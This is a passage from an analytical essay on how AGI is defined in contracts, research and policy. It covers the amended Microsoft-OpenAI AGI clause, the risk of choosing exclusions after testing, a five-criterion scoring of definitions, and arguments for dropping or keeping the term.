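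In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement. Payments to Microsoft would now run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but it would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis firm, interprets the amendment the same way. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the companies have not explained the change or said whether the panel still has a role.

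The companies may have had commercial reasons unrelated to definitions. OpenAI had recently made a large deal with Amazon, a rival cloud provider, and the amendment let it sell all its products through any cloud. Still, after trying a general description, a profit test and a panel, the companies ended with two dates and a cap on payments. Those terms are easy to check because they don't depend on facts about AI. They suit a contract that divides money, but a safety law can't use a date in the same way because it has to apply whenever a machine becomes dangerous.

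### Objections to explicit clauses

One worry is that a developer will exclude whatever its machine can't do. Suppose a definition lists ten abilities, and a machine has an independent 80 per cent chance of passing the test for each.

| Rule | Chance that the machine qualifies |
|---|---|
| It must pass all ten | 11% |
| The drafter excludes two named abilities before testing | 17% |
| The developer excludes any two after seeing the results | 68% |

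The danger comes mainly from choosing the exclusions after the machine has been tested. A vague threshold has the same problem, because a definition that requires "most" abilities lets the machine fail any minority of them. If "most" meant eight out of ten, the chance of qualifying would also be 68 per cent. An exclusion that names two abilities in advance is much stricter, because the machine must pass all eight of the others.

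Critics also object that exclusions embed values, as *Unsocial Intelligence* argued about leaving out physical work. Thresholds embed values too, and an explicit clause at least makes the choice visible, though only to people who read the clause. Aguilera Briones draws on sociologists of measurement who argue that people trust a number because they don't see the judgements behind it. A headline score of 93 per cent looks more objective than "about as good as a person", even if the score depends on someone's decision to leave out nursing.

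A long list of tasks can also fail to test generality. If a definition names 500 tasks, a developer can train a machine on each of them, and the machine may learn only 500 separate skills. The drafter can reduce this risk by describing a broad range of work and drawing the test tasks from it later. A machine that could do all 500 published tasks but only 60 per cent of the other tasks in that range would have less than a 1 per cent chance of completing all ten tasks in a random sample of those others (0.6¹⁰). Specifying how testers choose the tasks is therefore more useful than lengthening the list.

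The remaining objection is correct that a definition can't consist only of things that AGI doesn't need. A stone would satisfy a definition that said only that a system need not be conscious, have a body or be perfect. Chen and colleagues do require breadth and depth of ability, but they set no exact threshold, so readers learn which complaints to ignore but not how much ability is enough. A definition has to state what AGI requires before exclusions can limit those requirements.

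### Trying three safeguards on real clauses

Most of the abuses would be harder if drafters fixed each clause before anyone knew the results, applied it to people as well as machines, and tied it to a stated purpose.

The $100 billion profit test meets the rule about timing, since the companies agreed on the figure long before OpenAI was profitable. It fails when applied to people, because nobody judges a person's intelligence by profit, and no teacher or nurse could pass. It meets the rule about purpose if the aim is to protect the earliest investors' returns, since the figure was the most they could receive, but not if the aim is to find out what a machine can do.

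The other clause is the "feasibility, not adoption" rule. Aguilera Briones mentions a version common in forecasting and risk research that requires AGI to be able to automate more than 90 per cent of the economic roles of 2025. Because the year is fixed, later changes to the list of jobs don't alter the requirement.

The clause could cover only machines that exist but aren't used, or it could also cover machines that engineers could build but haven't. Counting unused machines is fair, since a qualified accountant who is out of work can still do accounts. But nobody would call a school leaver a surgeon just because she could go to medical school. If the clause also counts unbuilt machines, as the survey definition of full automation does, the standard for machines is looser than the one for people.

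The clause is useful for early warnings, because a government that waited for adoption might act too late. It is much less useful for predicting unemployment, which depends on what firms actually do. Aguilera Briones adds that feasibility is hard to establish without deployment. A drafter could partly solve that problem by requiring a trial in a sample of workplaces, which is a form of deployment but doesn't require adoption across the whole economy.

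### Scoring definitions instead of machines

Aguilera Briones has a more systematic way to check a definition. He rates it as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- Testability: competent people could run a test and agree on the result.
- Generality: the definition requires either a broad set of subjects fixed in advance or success in conditions the machine wasn't prepared for.
- Autonomy: the definition makes clear whether the machine must set its own goals. Either answer can score high, but silence scores low.
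- Comparison: the definition gives a precise standard, such as a particular group of people.
- Stability: results remain comparable over time, even if someone revises the definition.

He scored one example from each of five families.

| Definition scored | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people on cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
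| OpenAI Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| "Levels of AGI" | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's definition, with the ARC tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

None of them scores high on stability. The ARC tests show how hard stability is to achieve. Their designers revised them openly and for good reasons, but the second version was so much harder that its scores aren't comparable with those from the first.

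The method also includes an audit of who controls a definition: who wrote it, who stands to gain from a verdict, who certifies that a machine has met it, who can check or challenge that decision, and who may revise the wording. Aguilera Briones doesn't turn these facts into a score, because a company's interest in a definition doesn't make the definition false. An interested company wrote the Charter's definition and can revise it internally, and nobody has the job of certifying that a system meets it. *A Definition of AGI* takes its domains from an independent theory of human intelligence, but its authors chose how to adapt the tests and weight the results.

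A company could write an exact definition and then change it the week before a test. The audit catches such changes, which better wording can't prevent. Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about governments that adopt definitions written elsewhere. He cites figures showing that 19 Latin American countries receive about 1.12 per cent of global investment in AI but produce about 6.6 per cent of the world's economic output. He thinks that such countries should be able to examine a foreign definition, challenge it and refuse later revisions, but that they don't need to write every definition themselves.

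The scores are less reliable than the questions they are based on. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, and he also composed the lowest-scoring definition from common formulations, so some of its faults may be his own. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Their definition is similar but specifies which human to compare against, so it should score better than "low" on comparison.

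He rates the testability of *A Definition of AGI* "high" because its battery is based on standard psychological tests. Another scorer might also question this rating, because graders choose the tests for machines and award the points by hand.

He acknowledges that nobody has tested whether independent scorers would agree, and he publishes his rules so that others can try. Their scores would need to match his more often than expected by chance. Of the 25 scores in the table, 8 are high, 13 partial and 4 low. A second scorer who assigned the same mix at random would match about 10 of them, so even 15 matches would show only weak agreement.

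### Dropping the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather abandon AGI as a research goal than repair its definition. They argue that a vague goal creates an illusion of consensus and makes it easy to reinterpret an experiment afterwards as progress. They also describe a "generality debt", by analogy with software shortcuts that take more work to fix later. A team that calls its system general can put off deciding what the system is for and how to test it, but it still has to make those decisions eventually, usually with more effort.

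They also worry about how the field chooses its goals. Researchers neglected deep learning, the approach behind today's language models, for decades for reasons that turned out to be wrong. A single goal for the whole field could lead to a similar mistake. They propose setting more goals, making them specific, and involving more disciplines and communities in choosing them. For a hospital, "reduce missed diagnoses without adding to doctors' workload" is a more useful goal than "build AGI". If the field needs one unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", but that is even harder to test than AGI.

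They accept that a disputed concept can be useful. Some scholars think that disagreement about privacy is healthy because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. Someone could defend the concept of AGI in the same way. But the comparison is limited, because people don't announce the arrival of privacy or make a revenue-share agreement depend on it, as they do with AGI.

Replacing the term "AGI" doesn't remove the choices that made it hard to define. Fletcher and Khan report that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers "transformative AI", which he would measure with an "economic Turing test". A machine passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing it is a machine. Transformative AI exists once machines can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This test is clearer than those in many definitions of AGI, but the jobs, the employers and the length of the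 trial still have to be specified. It also favours remote work, because a machine is hard to disguise in a job such as restaurant service. Amodei's "powerful AI" and the "superhuman adaptable intelligence" of Goldfeder and colleagues needed similar clauses.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving is more tolerant of vagueness. He thinks a vague target is clear from afar and that people dispute it only up close. Geometry makes this plausible. Suppose two destinations are 10 miles apart, one straight ahead of a traveller and the other off to the side. From 1,000 miles away, their directions differ by only about half a degree. From 10 miles away, they differ by 45 degrees, so the traveller has to choose between them.

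On Irving's view, researchers in 2007 didn't need to agree on whether AGI should match the median adult or the best expert, because every system was far below both. The choice matters much more in 2026, when some systems may have passed one standard but not the other. The view therefore gives a good reason to have tolerated a loose definition in the past and a reason to add clauses now.

It works less well when the definitions set different goals from the start. A developer who wants high scores on a fixed list of jobs can train on more examples of those jobs, while someone who follows Chollet has to build a system that needs fewer examples. The two would have planned different research even in 2007. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that the shared name hides such differences, and people planning research should name the ability they want to build. The name does less harm when someone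 only wants to say that machines are becoming more broadly capable, since both research programmes aim at that.
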